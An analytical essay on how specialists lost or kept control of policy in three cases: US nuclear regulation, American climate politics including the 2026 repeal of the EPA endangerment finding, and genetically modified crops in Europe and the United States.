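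The Joint Committee's legal monopoly on atomic energy bills should have kept rival committees out even after the coverage changed. Talbert, Jones and Baumgartner, in *Nonlegislative Hearings and Policy Change in Congress*, suggest how rivals get around such obstacles. Because the rules on hearings are looser than those on bills, ambitious chairs hold hearings that aren't about a bill to claim a new subject or to embarrass another committee into acting. Jones, Baumgartner and Talbert (2013), in *The Destruction of Issue Monopolies in Congress*, likewise describe new committees claiming issues that others already held. The House Interior Committee gained this kind of foothold in 1974, when it acquired oversight of civilian nuclear energy.

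### Whether a few dissenters did it

In October 1980 Robert Cohen and Robert Lichter sent a questionnaire to the 472 people they considered most important in American nuclear policy. The list covered industry executives, financiers, NRC officials, other regulators, senior members and staff of congressional committees, outside experts and leaders of activist groups. Fifty-eight percent replied. Cohen and Lichter reported in their 1983 article *Nuclear Power* that 95 percent of the outside experts supported nuclear power and 69 percent wanted to develop it rapidly. About four in five of the congressional respondents and of the regulators outside the NRC also supported nuclear power. All the activist leaders wanted to stop development at once, and two-thirds of them wanted to dismantle existing plants.

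The groups also disagreed about what kind of question nuclear power was. Every group except the activists thought technical and economic considerations should come first, while the activists put environmental, social and moral ones first and science last. Cohen and Lichter reasonably concluded that new cost-benefit studies would not change the activists' minds.

The survey is good evidence that most energy specialists still favoured nuclear power after they had lost control of it, though its categories exaggerate how isolated the activists were. Industry supplied 127 of the 274 replies and the activists 12. Only 27 percent of those approached in Congress replied. Some of the "outside experts" were consultants for firms that served the nuclear industry. But a separate survey of 279 energy scientists gave almost the same result, with 95 percent in favour and 70 percent for rapid development,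 so consultants alone can't account for the consensus. Some supporters still had reservations about reactors, and one in eight of the outside experts and one in five of the energy scientists thought the risks unacceptable.

Cohen and Lichter's explanation for the activists' success is weaker than their data. They argued that a small minority of scientists had prevailed because its members were more politically active than their colleagues and because a sympathetic national press carried their case to the public. A survey of opinions in 1980 cannot test this claim about the previous ten years. They also began from the fact that utilities had ordered no new plants since Three Mile Island, but orders had almost stopped before the accident. After a record year for orders in 1973, growth in electricity demand slowed, interest rates rose, and utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they ordered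 between 1975 and 1978.

Rising costs had several causes. Advocates of nuclear expansion produced most of the early cost studies and underestimated the engineering problems until the late 1970s. Pietro Nivola, a political scientist writing for the French institute Ifri, argued that economics explains the industry's later difficulties better than politics does. Critics also added to the costs. The economist Linda Cohen (1979), in *Essays on the Economics of Licensing Nuclear Power Plants*, studied plants licensed between 1967 and 1978 and found that public participation had a major effect on both licensing and plant costs. She blamed the regulators, who could not settle how much risk society should accept. Hearings about individual plants could therefore reopen that question but not resolve it.

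The dissenters also had real faults to point to. In 1975 a worker using a candle to look for air leaks at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama started a fire that burned through cables controlling safety equipment. The fire, the cooling tests and Three Mile Island gave the press three serious stories about reactor safety within a decade. A sympathetic press may well have made more of them than most experts thought they deserved.

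The dissenters probably mattered because they were experts. Ford and Kendall could question the Commission's witnesses on technical detail, and some of the Commission's own engineers agreed with them. Once the disagreement was public, outsiders could choose which specialists to trust instead of having to either trust specialists or ignore them.

### Whether the parties divided first

Nuclear power at first appealed to both the left and the right, through what Del Pero describes as a story of progress, plenty and energy independence. Even the Port Huron Statement of 1962, the manifesto of the radical group Students for a Democratic Society, included praise for nuclear energy's ability to power whole cities.

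Party conflict explains little of what happened up to 1974. Environmental groups and judges began the process, scientists continued it, the Commission itself asked for the split, and a Republican president signed it into law. The end of the Joint Committee looks more partisan. The Democratic majority in the House stripped it of its power, and newspapers attributed the vote to liberals who wanted to slow nuclear development. But activists in both parties had criticised the committee, and Democrats had controlled it since 1955, so the 1977 fight was largely between two groups of Democrats.

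By 1980 the party leaderships had clearly split over nuclear power. The Democratic platform that year promised to retire nuclear plants in an orderly way as alternatives became available, while the Republican platform called for more plants. By then the Commission had been gone for five years and the Joint Committee for three.

Ideology may have mattered earlier than party did. *Nuclear Cognition*, published by the Breakthrough Institute, a research group that favours nuclear power, dates the division among political elites to the 1960s. Both parties still had liberals and conservatives then, so a dispute could be ideological without dividing Republicans from Democrats. The case therefore counts against the claim that party conflict took control of the agenda from the experts, though a wider liberal distrust of industry and government may have helped to do so. Party conflict may later have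 made it harder for the experts to regain control.

### Allies in both parties, and a weaker regulator

The parties have since moved closer again on whether to build reactors. In 2024 Congress passed the ADVANCE Act, which aims to speed up approval of new reactor designs, with only two senators voting against it. E&E News' *Takeaways from the House’s big nuclear hearing* called it the most significant nuclear legislation in years. President Trump wants ten large reactors under construction by 2030 and has discussed making $80 billion available.

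The conflict is now over who controls the regulator. In May 2025 Trump signed several orders on nuclear power. In Executive Order 14300 he told the NRC to decide applications for new reactors within 18 months, to reorganise itself, and to reconsider the assumption that even very small doses of radiation carry some risk, on which its radiation limits are based. In June he dismissed Christopher Hanson, a Democratic commissioner, without giving a cause, and in July most Senate Democrats voted against a new term for the Republican chairman, David Wright. Hanson's dismissal was legally doubtful at the time, but the Supreme Court's ruling of June 2026 probably makes such dismissals lawful.

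Many specialists welcome the faster pace. Nine former NRC commissioners wrote to Congress in June 2025 to support ending mandatory hearings, the requirement that dates from the dispute near Detroit (Nuclear News, 2025). The American Nuclear Society, which publishes the magazine and represents nuclear engineers and scientists, also gathered a group of experts to compare Trump's orders with its established positions and advise on how to carry out the orders. By then the orders were already in force, and the experts were commenting on an agenda that the White House had written. They liked the parts that happened to match what they had long wanted.

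Others in the field worry that the changes are coming too fast. An article in Nuclear News (2025) argued that simultaneous court rulings, new laws and presidential orders were overwhelming the NRC and risked unsettling the investors they were meant to attract. The NRC was due to begin reorganising in the summer of 2026 around new reactors, operating reactors, and materials and waste.

Another of the 2025 orders told the Energy Department to approve certain test reactors under its own authority, so some reactors may bypass the NRC. A department with the job of promoting nuclear power therefore again judges whether some reactors are safe, an arrangement Congress ended in 1974. In February 2026, the department also excluded advanced reactors from the usual procedures of the environmental law at issue in the Calvert Cliffs case, according to Nuclear News (2026).

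Engineers who want to build reactors have regained powerful allies, but not control of the agenda. The president sets the targets and deadlines, and a later president could change them. Political support also cannot remove the problem of cost. The two newest large reactors in the United States, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, began operating in 2023 and 2024, about seven years late and at more than twice the original cost estimate.

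Specialists who see a danger need a way to make it known. In 1972 the doubts of engineers in Tennessee and Idaho became public because outsiders had forced a hearing and sought out those doubts. NRC staff can now formally dispute the agency's decisions through its Differing Views Program. The agency changed the program in March 2026, and Nuclear News (2026) traced the changes to the ADVANCE Act and Executive Order 14300.

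## Climate change: from shared concern to party division in the United States

Climate scientists' power came from defining the problem, since nobody could detect a slow rise in the world's average temperature without them. They never had a legal monopoly like the Joint Committee's. For a few years around 1990, leaders of both American parties accepted the scientists' account, which makes climate change a better test of the partisan explanation than nuclear power.

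Al Gore had studied as an undergraduate with Roger Revelle, an early researcher of global warming. When the Reagan administration cut a new climate research programme, Gore, by then a Democratic congressman, led hearings against the cuts, and the government reversed some of them. The administration was still open to action on the climate, and it did more than any other government to design the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which two United Nations agencies set up in 1988. According to the historian Spencer Weart, this was partly because officials worried about what independent scientists might announce and preferred a body that answered to governments. Scientists write the panel's reports, but government delegates approve the summaries line by line. This limits the scientists' freedom, but governments can't easily dismiss summaries they have approved.

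In June 1988, during a severe drought, the NASA scientist James Hansen told a Senate committee that he was 99 percent confident that the recent warming was more than natural variation. Many climate scientists thought the evidence was not yet that strong, and a few criticized him publicly. Politicians in both parties were less cautious. George H. W. Bush, the Republican candidate for president, promised to fight the greenhouse effect with "the White House effect". Senator Timothy Wirth, a Colorado Democrat, wanted to "try to ride the global warming issue" because he thought saving energy was good policy even if the theory was wrong. Environmental groups also found the issue useful because it connected their campaigns on forests, air pollution and energy.

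President George H. W. Bush signed the United Nations climate convention in 1992. The Senate approved it by a standing count that did not record names, a method it normally uses when the result is not in doubt. The convention set no binding limits on emissions, partly because Bush's negotiators had opposed them. The senators had agreed to a goal and a procedure for further talks, neither of which cost the oil and coal industries much.

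### The first proposals with a price

Bill Clinton chose Gore as his running mate in 1992, and environmental groups including the Sierra Club endorsed them. In 1993 Clinton proposed a tax on the energy content of fuels, measured in British thermal units. The tax was unpopular. It was also poorly designed as a climate policy, because it exempted solar, wind and geothermal power but covered nuclear and hydroelectric power, which emit almost no carbon dioxide. Each time the White House exempted an industry, others asked for the same treatment. The House passed the tax in a budget bill that no Republican supported, but the Senate replaced it with a small rise in the petrol tax. In 1994 several Democrats who had voted for the energy tax lost their seats, though gun control and other issues also hurt the party that year, and Republicans won the House for the first time in forty years. The new majority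 held fewer climate hearings and invited about as many sceptics as mainstream scientists to testify.

In July 1997 the Senate voted 95–0 for a resolution by Robert Byrd, a Democrat from coal-mining West Virginia, and Chuck Hagel, a Republican from Nebraska. The resolution rejected any treaty that would limit rich countries' emissions without also committing developing countries to limits, or that would seriously harm the American economy. That December Gore flew to Kyoto to rescue the treaty talks, and negotiators agreed on a protocol that limited only rich countries' emissions. The Clinton administration signed it but never sent it to the Senate. In 2001 President George W. Bush announced that the United States would not carry it out.

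Democrats and Republicans together ruled out the kind of treaty that Gore went on to negotiate, so the Byrd-Hagel vote doesn't fit a purely partisan account. Voters divided by party at about the same time. Researchers who surveyed Americans before and after the administration's publicity campaign for Kyoto found that overall opinion had barely moved, but that strong Democrats had shifted towards Clinton's policy and strong Republicans away from it. Zaller's model predicts this split when party leaders send opposite messages.

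### How companies and think tanks manufactured doubt

Fossil fuel and manufacturing companies founded the Global Climate Coalition in 1989 to oppose limits on emissions, and it spent tens of millions of dollars on advertising and political donations. Its technical advisers told it in a 1995 briefing that the scientific basis of the greenhouse effect was "well established and cannot be denied", but the coalition kept telling the public that the science was uncertain. In 1998 a group working with the American Petroleum Institute, the oil industry's trade association, drafted a publicity plan that defined victory as the point when average citizens recognised uncertainties in climate science.

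Making climate science look unsettled was much easier than proving the scientists wrong. The campaign needed only a few people with scientific credentials who would say that the question was open. Conservative think tanks, some with fossil fuel money, gave these people affiliations and published their work. Reporters who wanted to be fair then quoted one scientist from each side. Maxwell and Jules Boykoff studied four leading American newspapers from 1988 to 2002 and found that about half the articles they sampled gave roughly equal weight to human and natural causes of warming. Readers of such coverage could reasonably conclude that scientists were evenly split.

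The sociologists Aaron McCright and Riley Dunlap analysed 224 documents on global warming that 14 conservative think tanks circulated between 1990 and 1997. About seven in ten attacked the evidence for warming, about six in ten argued that the proposed policies would do harm, mostly to the economy, and roughly one in eight claimed that warming would bring benefits. Many documents therefore made more than one argument. Doubt about the science helps an author who believes a policy costs too much, because it makes any cost look excessive.

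The first of these documents appeared in 1991, and for several years only a handful came out each year, mostly from one think tank, the Marshall Institute. They became common only in 1996 and 1997, after Republicans had won Congress and as the Kyoto talks approached. So the think tanks can hardly have caused the revolt against the 1993 energy tax, and they may partly have followed the politicians they were trying to persuade. But the count omits advertising and private lobbying, so it probably understates the industry's early efforts.

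From the late 1990s, BP, Shell, Ford and other companies left the coalition, which had largely shut down by 2002. Leading newspapers stopped presenting the two sides as equal soon afterwards, but the parties kept moving apart. Manufactured doubt may have helped start the division, but by then other forces were sustaining it.

### Whether the division was avoidable

Jeffrey Heninger, a researcher at a group that studies the future of artificial intelligence, argued in a 2024 report, *Why Did Environmentalism Become Partisan?*, that environmentalists could have prevented the split.

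Heninger's first premise is that nothing about environmental issues made partisan division inevitable. AI Impacts' *Environmentalism in the United States Is Unusually Partisan* compares the environment with other issues, other countries and earlier decades. By most measures, the environment divides Americans more than almost any other issue. France and South Korea have intense party conflict but almost none over the environment, and American Republicans and Democrats held similar views on it as recently as the late 1980s. Republicans already wanted smaller government when Reagan backed the treaty to protect the ozone layer, so this belief can't explain why they later turned against environmental policy. Heninger infers that a series of choices by particular people caused the division.

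In the 1980s, environmentalists and climate scientists worked with Gore and other Democrats and did not seriously look for a Republican ally of Gore's standing. Heninger argues that they still had time to find one, because most conservative think tanks took no public position on climate change until about 1996. Meanwhile, the energy tax and the Kyoto Protocol, both badly designed, gave Republicans something to campaign against.

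Heninger's third premise is that partisanship did not help the environmental movement. He counted major environmental laws and amendments since 1945 and found that many more passed from the 1960s to the 1980s than later. The Senate unanimously approved four environmental treaties in the 1970s and 1980s, but between 1989 and 2001 the United States signed four that the Senate never approved. Presidents then reversed one another's policies. Obama negotiated the Paris climate agreement, Trump withdrew from it, Biden rejoined it, and Trump withdrew again.

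A critic who wrote a mock peer review of Heninger's report accepted that it documented the division well but thought its main conclusion unsupported. The critic objected that Heninger rules out the explanations he considers plausible and attributes the division to whatever is left, which is a weak method for a complicated historical trend. Most of his evidence concerns Gore and Clinton, who were politicians rather than leaders of the environmental movement. He also does not say what environmentalists should have done differently or what would have followed, and he seems to assume that they could have produced a Republican equivalent of Al Gore.

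The critic offered a rival explanation. Environmentalists and fossil fuel companies had opposed interests, and both were strong enough to win a party's support. They clashed in the 1990s because that was when governments first proposed policies that would cut deeply into the companies' profits. Without Gore, perhaps neither party would have wanted serious action. He came very close to winning the presidency in 2000, and had he won, the alliance might have looked like a good decision.

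The rival explanation fits the dates better than Heninger's does. The parties agreed about climate change until they first faced substantial costs for acting on it. But a conflict of interest doesn't by itself explain why voters divided by party. Coal miners in West Virginia were mostly Democrats in 1997, and their senator wrote the resolution against the treaty. If interests alone had caused the division, the country might have split by region, according to where fossil fuels were produced.

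The political scientists Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula analysed decades of American news coverage of climate change and found that organised sceptics featured less often than accounts of manufactured doubt would suggest. Democratic politicians appeared more often than Republicans and consistently supported action, while Republican messages were mixed until fairly recently. In later work, Merkley and Stecula found evidence that Republican voters had become more sceptical partly in reaction to Democratic politicians. This supports Heninger's view that the link with one party did damage, but the messages came from politicians like Gore, who would have spoken about the climate whatever the Sierra Club advised.

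The years after Kyoto also partly test the strategy Heninger recommends. The Republican senator John McCain co-sponsored a bill for a cap-and-trade system, in which the government limits total emissions and companies trade permits. In 2007 several environmental groups joined companies such as General Electric and Duke Energy to press for a similar law, and in 2008 both presidential candidates supported one. The House passed a bill in 2009 by 219 votes to 212, with eight Republicans in favour, but the Senate never voted on it. In 2010 Bob Inglis, a Republican congressman who accepted the science and had proposed a carbon tax, lost his primary. Republicans were open to persuasion for longer than Heninger's account suggests, but allies in both parties and in industry still could not pass a costly law.

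His third premise is only partly right. Congress may have passed fewer environmental laws after 1990 because it had already passed the basic ones. An alliance with one party also eventually produced a major law. In 2022 Democrats enacted the largest climate spending programme in the country's history without any Republican votes, though Republicans repealed much of it three years later. Partisanship probably made advocates' victories bigger but less durable.

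Overall, the evidence supports Heninger's claim that the United States could have avoided such a deep division, but it gives much less support to the claim that environmentalists could have prevented it.

### The removal of scientists from federal work

Climate scientists kept several official roles as the parties divided, partly because Congress had created some of them while the parties still agreed. A 1990 law requires the government to publish a National Climate Assessment, a review of how climate change affects the country, every four years. The most recent edition, *Fifth National Climate Assessment* (Crimmins, 2023), describes itself as the government's foremost report on the subject.

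In April 2025 the Trump administration halted work on the sixth National Climate Assessment, due in 2028, and dismissed its authors, who numbered more than 400 according to *Trump administration’s climate skepticism effort violated federal law, judge rules* (Los Angeles Times, 2026). That summer the government took the website with the earlier assessments offline. *Trump Administration Moves to Amend National Climate Study* (Pacenza, Stoll and Chernila, 2026) notes that the site had been the public's main way to reach them. The 1990 law required a report but did not protect its authors from dismissal.

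Energy Secretary Chris Wright chose five scientists, all known for doubting mainstream findings, to write a different review. They published it in July 2025 and argued that the dangers of warming had been exaggerated. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) cited it days later in a proposal to withdraw its 2009 endangerment finding.

The EPA's endangerment finding was the most important link between climate science and American policy. The Clean Air Act requires the EPA to limit vehicle pollution it judges to endanger public health or welfare. In 2007 the Supreme Court ruled in *Massachusetts v. EPA* that greenhouse gases count as air pollutants under the Act and that the agency could not refuse to judge them for reasons unrelated to the science. Two years later the EPA found that six greenhouse gases endangered public health and welfare. The law then required it to limit these gases from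 vehicles, and even Trump's first administration left the finding in place.

Scientists quickly answered the Energy Department's review. Andrew Dessler of Texas A&M University led 85 climate scientists in writing a detailed rebuttal, and 114 public health researchers sent the EPA another. Some scientists objected to how the review had used their work. Kristie Ebi, an epidemiologist, told Inside Climate News (*Trump Administration Dropped Controversial Climate Report*) that the review had cited her finding that some crops grow faster with more carbon dioxide but left out the loss of nutrients. In experiments with doubled carbon dioxide, the protein in wheat and rice fell by about 10 percent and the B vitamins by about 30 percent.

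The National Academies also reviewed the evidence and paid for the work from their own endowments. In *Effects of Human-Caused Greenhouse Gas Emissions on U.S. Climate, Health, and Welfare* (2025), they concluded that the 2009 finding was accurate and that the evidence for it had become stronger.

Two advocacy groups, the Environmental Defense Fund and the Union of Concerned Scientists, sued over how Wright had set up his group. They relied on the 1972 law on advisory committees, which a judge later applied to Kennedy's vaccine panel too. According to a timeline by Harvard's environmental and energy law programme (EELP), the judge in their case refused to issue an early injunction but later ordered the department to release the group's records. In January 2026, after Wright had disbanded the group, the judge ruled that the department had broken the law's rules on open meetings, public records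 and fair balance. He did not decide whether the review was correct.

### Winning on the science and losing the rule

In February 2026 the EPA withdrew the endangerment finding and all greenhouse gas limits for vehicles, having dropped its scientific argument for doing so. *5 highlights in EPA's big climate rollback* (Guillén and Chemnick, 2026) cites a footnote in which the agency declined to use the Energy Department's review "in light of concerns raised by some commenters". Dessler thought officials had left the review out because they could not defend it in court. That seems likely, since environmental lawyers had warned that the agency could lose if it ignored the National Academies.

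But the EPA went ahead with the repeal on legal grounds, concluding that the Clean Air Act gives it no authority to regulate vehicle emissions in response to global climate change. It argued that "air pollution" in the Act means pollution with local or regional effects, and that American vehicles contribute too little to warming for limits on them to matter. It described the question as one of statutory interpretation, outside the National Academies' field. In their main estimate, its economists projected that the repeal would save $1.3 trillion by 2055 but cost almost $1.5 trillion, mostly for fuel and repairs, without counting any harm from the extra warming.

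The Union of Concerned Scientists argues in *The Trump EPA’s Endangerment Finding Repeal* that the EPA is still disputing the science but calling it a legal argument. This is partly fair, because how much vehicles add to warming is a scientific question. But whether a small share of a global problem is large enough to regulate is mostly a question of law and values, and the EPA based most of its case on the latter.

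Twenty-four states and several advocacy groups challenged the repeal in court, and the case was still pending in mid-November 2026 (Jones, *GHG Emission Standards Face Federal Court Tests*, 2026). Harvard EELP's *Eliminating the Foundation* (2026) describes a possible conflict with the Supreme Court's 2007 decision and notes that Congress has since passed laws that build on the authority the EPA now says it lacks. If the courts accept the agency's reading, later presidents could not use the Act to limit greenhouse gases, however strong the evidence of harm became, unless Congress restored that power.

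### What climate scientists can still do

Climate scientists can still assess the evidence and publish it, and they can make a false scientific claim harder to rely on. The EPA's retreat from the Energy Department's review is the clearest example. *After Trump Scraps Key Climate Report, Scientists Plow Ahead Anyway* (2026), a notice from the Society of Environmental Journalists, reports that some of the dismissed authors decided to continue the sixth assessment outside government. Climate.us, an independent website, copied the fifth assessment and put it back online. The Intergovernmental Panel continues its work, although in January 2026 Trump ordered the United States to leave both the panel and the 1992 convention.

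Climate scientists have lost much of their control over what the government publishes in their name. In July 2026, Waldman reported in *The administration has a new climate change office* that the administration had revived the programme that produces the national climate assessment and put Matthew Wielicki in charge. Wielicki, a former University of Alabama geochemist who often criticises climate science on social media, had been asking his followers there for ideas about what the next edition should include.

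In August the programme proposed to amend the 2023 assessment and label its worst-case projections implausible. The administration had some scientific support for this. SEJ's *Trump Administration Proposes Changes To Biden-Era Climate Report* (2026) links the proposal to a statement by United Nations scientists earlier in the year that a worst-case scenario was no longer plausible.

Robert Kopp, a climate scientist at Rutgers University, agreed that nobody should treat that scenario as the expected future. In Kopp (2026), *Comment on proposed amendment to the Fifth National Climate Assessment*, he cited projections that put the chance of reaching its level of trapped heat by 2100 at 0.5 percent. But the 2023 assessment had already labelled it "Very High", and flood-defence planners routinely study events they don't expect. Researchers also run extreme scenarios to learn how the climate behaves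 at 3 or 4 degrees of warming, which the world could reach with lower emissions. Kopp considered the most optimistic scenario even less likely, yet Pacenza and colleagues note that the programme proposed no warning about that one.

Kopp asked the programme to withdraw the amendment and leave the question to the sixth assessment, with the usual peer review. He had to send this request to Wielicki during a two-week comment period open to anyone. The scientists now working outside government can choose their own questions, but federal agencies don't have to use their answers.

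## Genetically modified crops: control lost in Europe and mostly kept in the United States

Unlike American climate scientists, who lost much of their control after the parties divided, European biologists lost control of genetically modified crops even though governments of the left and the right often took the same side. Before any such crop existed, biologists had tried to settle the question of safety themselves.

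In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus could cause uncontrolled growth in hamster cells, and after a colleague objected, Berg dropped the plan. Others soon found easy ways to join DNA from different species, producing what biologists call recombinant DNA. In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to pause the riskiest experiments.

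In February 1975 biologists met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, to decide whether to end the pause. *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research* (Peterson, 2010) counts 153 participants, made up of 133 molecular biologists, 16 journalists and 4 lawyers. They argued fiercely until somebody suggested matching the precautions to each experiment's risk, so that nobody had to vote for or against the whole field. The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* set out four levels of containment. The lowest required little more than laboratory coats and a ban on eating at the bench, and the highest required air locks and showers. The participants postponed a few experiments, such as those using toxin genes. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the research, issued guidelines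 in 1976 that followed the same plan.

### What the scientists left out

The Asilomar organisers deliberately kept biological weapons off the agenda. David Baltimore, one of them, told the opening session that the technique was "possibly the most potent technology for biological warfare" but that the meeting was not the place to discuss it. A working group had drafted a call for a treaty against such weapons, but the organisers left it out of the final statement. *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas* (Cobb, 2025) reports that the Soviet Union had already begun a secret programme to develop such weapons.

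The participants also discussed how to do the research safely but not whether to do it. The organisers invited one member of Science for the People, a left-wing group of scientists, but he could not come, and they turned down the junior colleague he suggested instead. The group sent a document, which the biologist Sydney Brenner said most people "just read and threw away".

A narrow agenda made agreement possible, and some participants feared that governments would step in if the scientists could not agree. But the participants admitted that they knew little about how engineered bacteria would survive outdoors, and that molecular biologists did not usually do the experiments needed to find out. This gap mattered a great deal for farming, because their whole scheme depended on containment, and a crop in an open field cannot be contained.

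### A city council takes up the question

Harvard's plan for a new laboratory soon brought the argument to Cambridge, Massachusetts. Some Harvard biologists opposed it, a local newspaper took up their complaints, and the city council held two crowded hearings in the summer of 1976. Mayor Alfred Vellucci, who loathed Harvard, warned of something that could "crawl out of the laboratory, such as a Frankenstein". According to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*, the council voted 5–4 for a three-month moratorium on the experiments that needed the strictest containment. The council later extended the moratorium by three months.

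The council also wanted a review board, and the city manager, James Sullivan, had to choose its members. He rejected a panel of scientists. In a letter to the council, Sullivan (1976) wrote that the issue had reached the city because scientists disagreed, and that he doubted he could find knowledgeable ones who had not already taken a side. He appointed residents instead, including a nun, a structural engineer, a former mayor and a doctor who specialised in infectious diseases.

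The board listened to both sides for four months. In December it recommended letting the research go ahead under the NIH guidelines, with some local additions. The council agreed unanimously in February 1977, with even Vellucci voting in favor. Cambridge Day (2026) reports that eight other cities and two states passed their own laws on DNA research.

Scientists could no longer decide who questioned their research, but they got nearly the outcome they wanted. Members of Congress proposed several federal laws in 1977 and 1978, but biologists lobbied hard against them and none passed. Some biologists blamed the pause itself for the alarm. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, called it "a silly emotional response", according to Distillations, a history of science magazine. The pause may have added to the alarm, since one Cambridge resident recalled that people took it as an admission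 of guilt. But the Harvard dispute would probably have reached the council anyway, because the biologists who objected to the laboratory wanted outside help.

### Old laws for new plants

In 1984, with companies hoping to test engineered organisms outdoors, a White House working group considered whether the United States needed a new law. It decided that existing laws would mostly be enough. The Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Coordinated Framework for Regulation of Biotechnology* (1986) divided products by use, assigning food and medicines to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), microbial pesticides to the Environmental Protection Agency, and plants to the Agriculture Department, which would regulate them mostly under laws written to keep out plant pests. The group said that existing laws would protect the public sooner and give companies more certainty, and that the products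 were too varied for one statute. It also wanted to avoid "impeding the growth of an infant industry".

The United States created no new agency to regulate modified crops, so Congress never had to vote on whether Americans should have them. Specialists reviewed each crop as a technical matter. In 1992 the FDA decided to treat food from modified plants much like any other food, and companies consulted it voluntarily.

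The public had not agreed to this arrangement. Peck (2020), a law professor, attributes its creation and survival to an imbalance between the branches of government. The White House could act alone, but Congress would have had to pass a law to undo the arrangement. Sheingate (2006), in *Promotion Versus Precaution*, analysed congressional hearings and found that modified crops went to different kinds of committee than stem cells and cloning did, and that Congress heard about different risks and benefits. American policy promoted the crops but was cautious about stem cells and cloning.

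Farmers planted the first large commercial genetically modified crops in 1996, and by 2000 more than half of American soybeans were modified. By then, opponents of the technology also had to contend with the farmers who used it.

### How Europe turned

European law was stricter from the start. A 1990 directive covered organisms based on how they were made rather than what they were for, and any member state could object to an approval. But shoppers did not seem to mind modified food at first. From February 1996, two British supermarket chains sold plenty of purée made from modified tomatoes, which they labelled clearly and priced below the ordinary kind.

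In March 1996 the British government announced that BSE, or mad cow disease, had probably infected people who ate beef. For years ministers had cited scientific advice that beef was safe, and in 1990 one of them had offered his young daughter a burger in front of the cameras. A few months after the announcement, the first genetically modified soybeans arrived from the United States, mixed with ordinary ones, so shoppers could not avoid them. The soybeans had nothing to do with BSE, but the assurances that they were safe sounded much like the earlier ones about beef.

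Greenpeace, Friends of the Earth and the Soil Association, which represents organic farmers, led the campaign against genetically modified crops. Their most important victories were over food companies. In April 1999 the supermarket chain Tesco and the British arms of Unilever and Nestlé promised, within days of each other, to remove modified ingredients. The companies lost little by doing so, since the crops mostly benefited farmers and no customer had asked for the ingredients.

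European governments were already turning against genetically modified crops. In January 1997 the European Commission approved an insect-resistant maize that most member states had opposed. Austria and Luxembourg banned it within weeks, and the European Parliament condemned the Commission by 407 votes to 2. Approvals stopped in late 1998. In June 1999 ministers from Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg said they would block any new ones until the EU had rules for labelling and tracing the products. The halt was never written into law, but it lasted until May 2004, when the Commission approved a sweetcorn for import. A World Trade Organization panel later ruled that the delay had broken trade rules, without deciding whether the crops were safe.

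### Opinions without majorities

Since 2003 the European Food Safety Authority has assessed each crop. This formally gave scientists a stronger position than before, but member states still vote on the result and have almost never reached a qualified majority either way.

In 2001 the American company Pioneer applied to grow an insect-resistant maize called 1507, and the Authority first gave a favourable opinion in 2005. In 2013 an EU court ruled that the Commission had unlawfully failed to act on the application. When ministers voted in February 2014, nineteen countries opposed the maize, five supported it and four abstained, including Germany. The nineteen did not have enough weighted votes to reject it, so the Commission could have approved the maize itself, but it never did.

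Member states also deadlock over imports of modified crops, but the Commission has approved dozens of them for food and animal feed without a majority, because European livestock farmers depend on imported soya. In 2015 it admitted that deciding on modified crops without the support of member states, which the procedure had treated as an exception, had become the norm. The Authority's opinions therefore have considerable influence over what European cattle eat, which few voters think about, but very little over what European farmers grow.

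In 2015 the EU let governments ban cultivation for reasons unrelated to safety, such as land use or farm policy. Ministers no longer had to dispute the scientists' safety findings to justify a ban. Seventeen countries and four regions of other countries soon used the rule. One older variety of maize, grown mostly in Spain, is still the only modified crop that European farmers plant commercially.

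These fights did not split along left-right lines. A conservative minister banned the maize in Germany in 2009, France banned it under a centre-right president, and Hungary's right-wing government wrote GM-free farming into the constitution in 2011. Spain allowed the crop under both of its main parties, and Tony Blair's Labour government in Britain was friendlier to the technology than most. Parties still mattered somewhat, because Greens opposed the crops everywhere and held the environment ministries in France and Italy when those countries helped to stop approvals in 1999. But the Greens were small and had always been hostile, so they can hardly explain the vote of 407 to 2.

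The European case is strong evidence against the claim that experts lose control because an issue becomes partisan. Experts lost control there after genetically modified crops drew attention and acquired a hostile image, as Baumgartner and Jones would expect. But opponents also needed a way to block approvals, and each of fifteen governments could obstruct one. Americans had their own scare in 2000, when maize approved only for animals turned up in taco shells. Companies recalled hundreds of products, but opponents found no comparable way to block the next crop.

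### Three kinds of expert

Most molecular biologists wanted to know whether the altered plant was dangerous in itself, while ecologists cared about its effects on the field and its surroundings. In 1999 researchers at Cornell University reported that 44 percent of monarch butterfly caterpillars died after four days on leaves dusted with pollen from an insect-resistant maize, while none died on leaves with ordinary pollen. The Agriculture Department then brought university, government and industry scientists together to study real fields, and in 2001 they concluded that caterpillars there were rarely exposed to enough pollen to be at risk.

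British ecologists ran much larger trials, comparing modified and ordinary crops in more than 200 fields. In 2003 they reported fewer weeds and fewer of some insects in fields of modified beet and oilseed rape, but more in fields of modified maize. The differences came from the weedkiller that each crop allowed farmers to use, not from the inserted gene. A molecular biologist who said the gene had done no harm and an ecologist who said that growing the beet had done harm could therefore both be right.

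In a focus-group study across five European countries, published in 2001, participants rarely demanded zero risk. They asked who would benefit and who would be responsible for mistakes, and they often mentioned BSE. This supports Hicks's view that values lay behind the dispute, though focus groups can't show how common these concerns were.

Specialists disagreed in both Europe and the United States, but the law determined whose concerns officials had to address. A 2001 EU directive required assessors to consider indirect and delayed effects on the environment, so governments that wanted to reject a crop could cite ecologists. American plant-pest law left much less room for those concerns, and specialists resolved the dispute over monarch butterflies among themselves.

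### Labels and Kennedy's movement in the United States

American opponents could not persuade the federal agencies, so they eventually turned to the states and asked them to require labels on genetically modified food. Food companies spent heavily against a California ballot measure in 2012 and narrowly defeated it. But Vermont passed a labelling law in 2014, due to take effect in July 2016, and the companies wanted Congress to replace it with a single national rule.

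In July 2015 the House voted 275 to 150 for a bill to block state labelling laws. The vote looked fairly partisan, with 45 Democrats in favour and 12 Republicans against. After that bill stalled in the Senate, Pat Roberts, a Republican from Kansas, and Debbie Stabenow, a Democrat from Michigan, wrote a compromise that required companies to disclose modified ingredients but let them do so through a code that shoppers scan with a phone. It passed the Senate by 63 to 30 and the House by 306 to 117, and President Obama signed it. Members of both parties from farming states had strong reasons to support it, while opponents included Vermont's senators.

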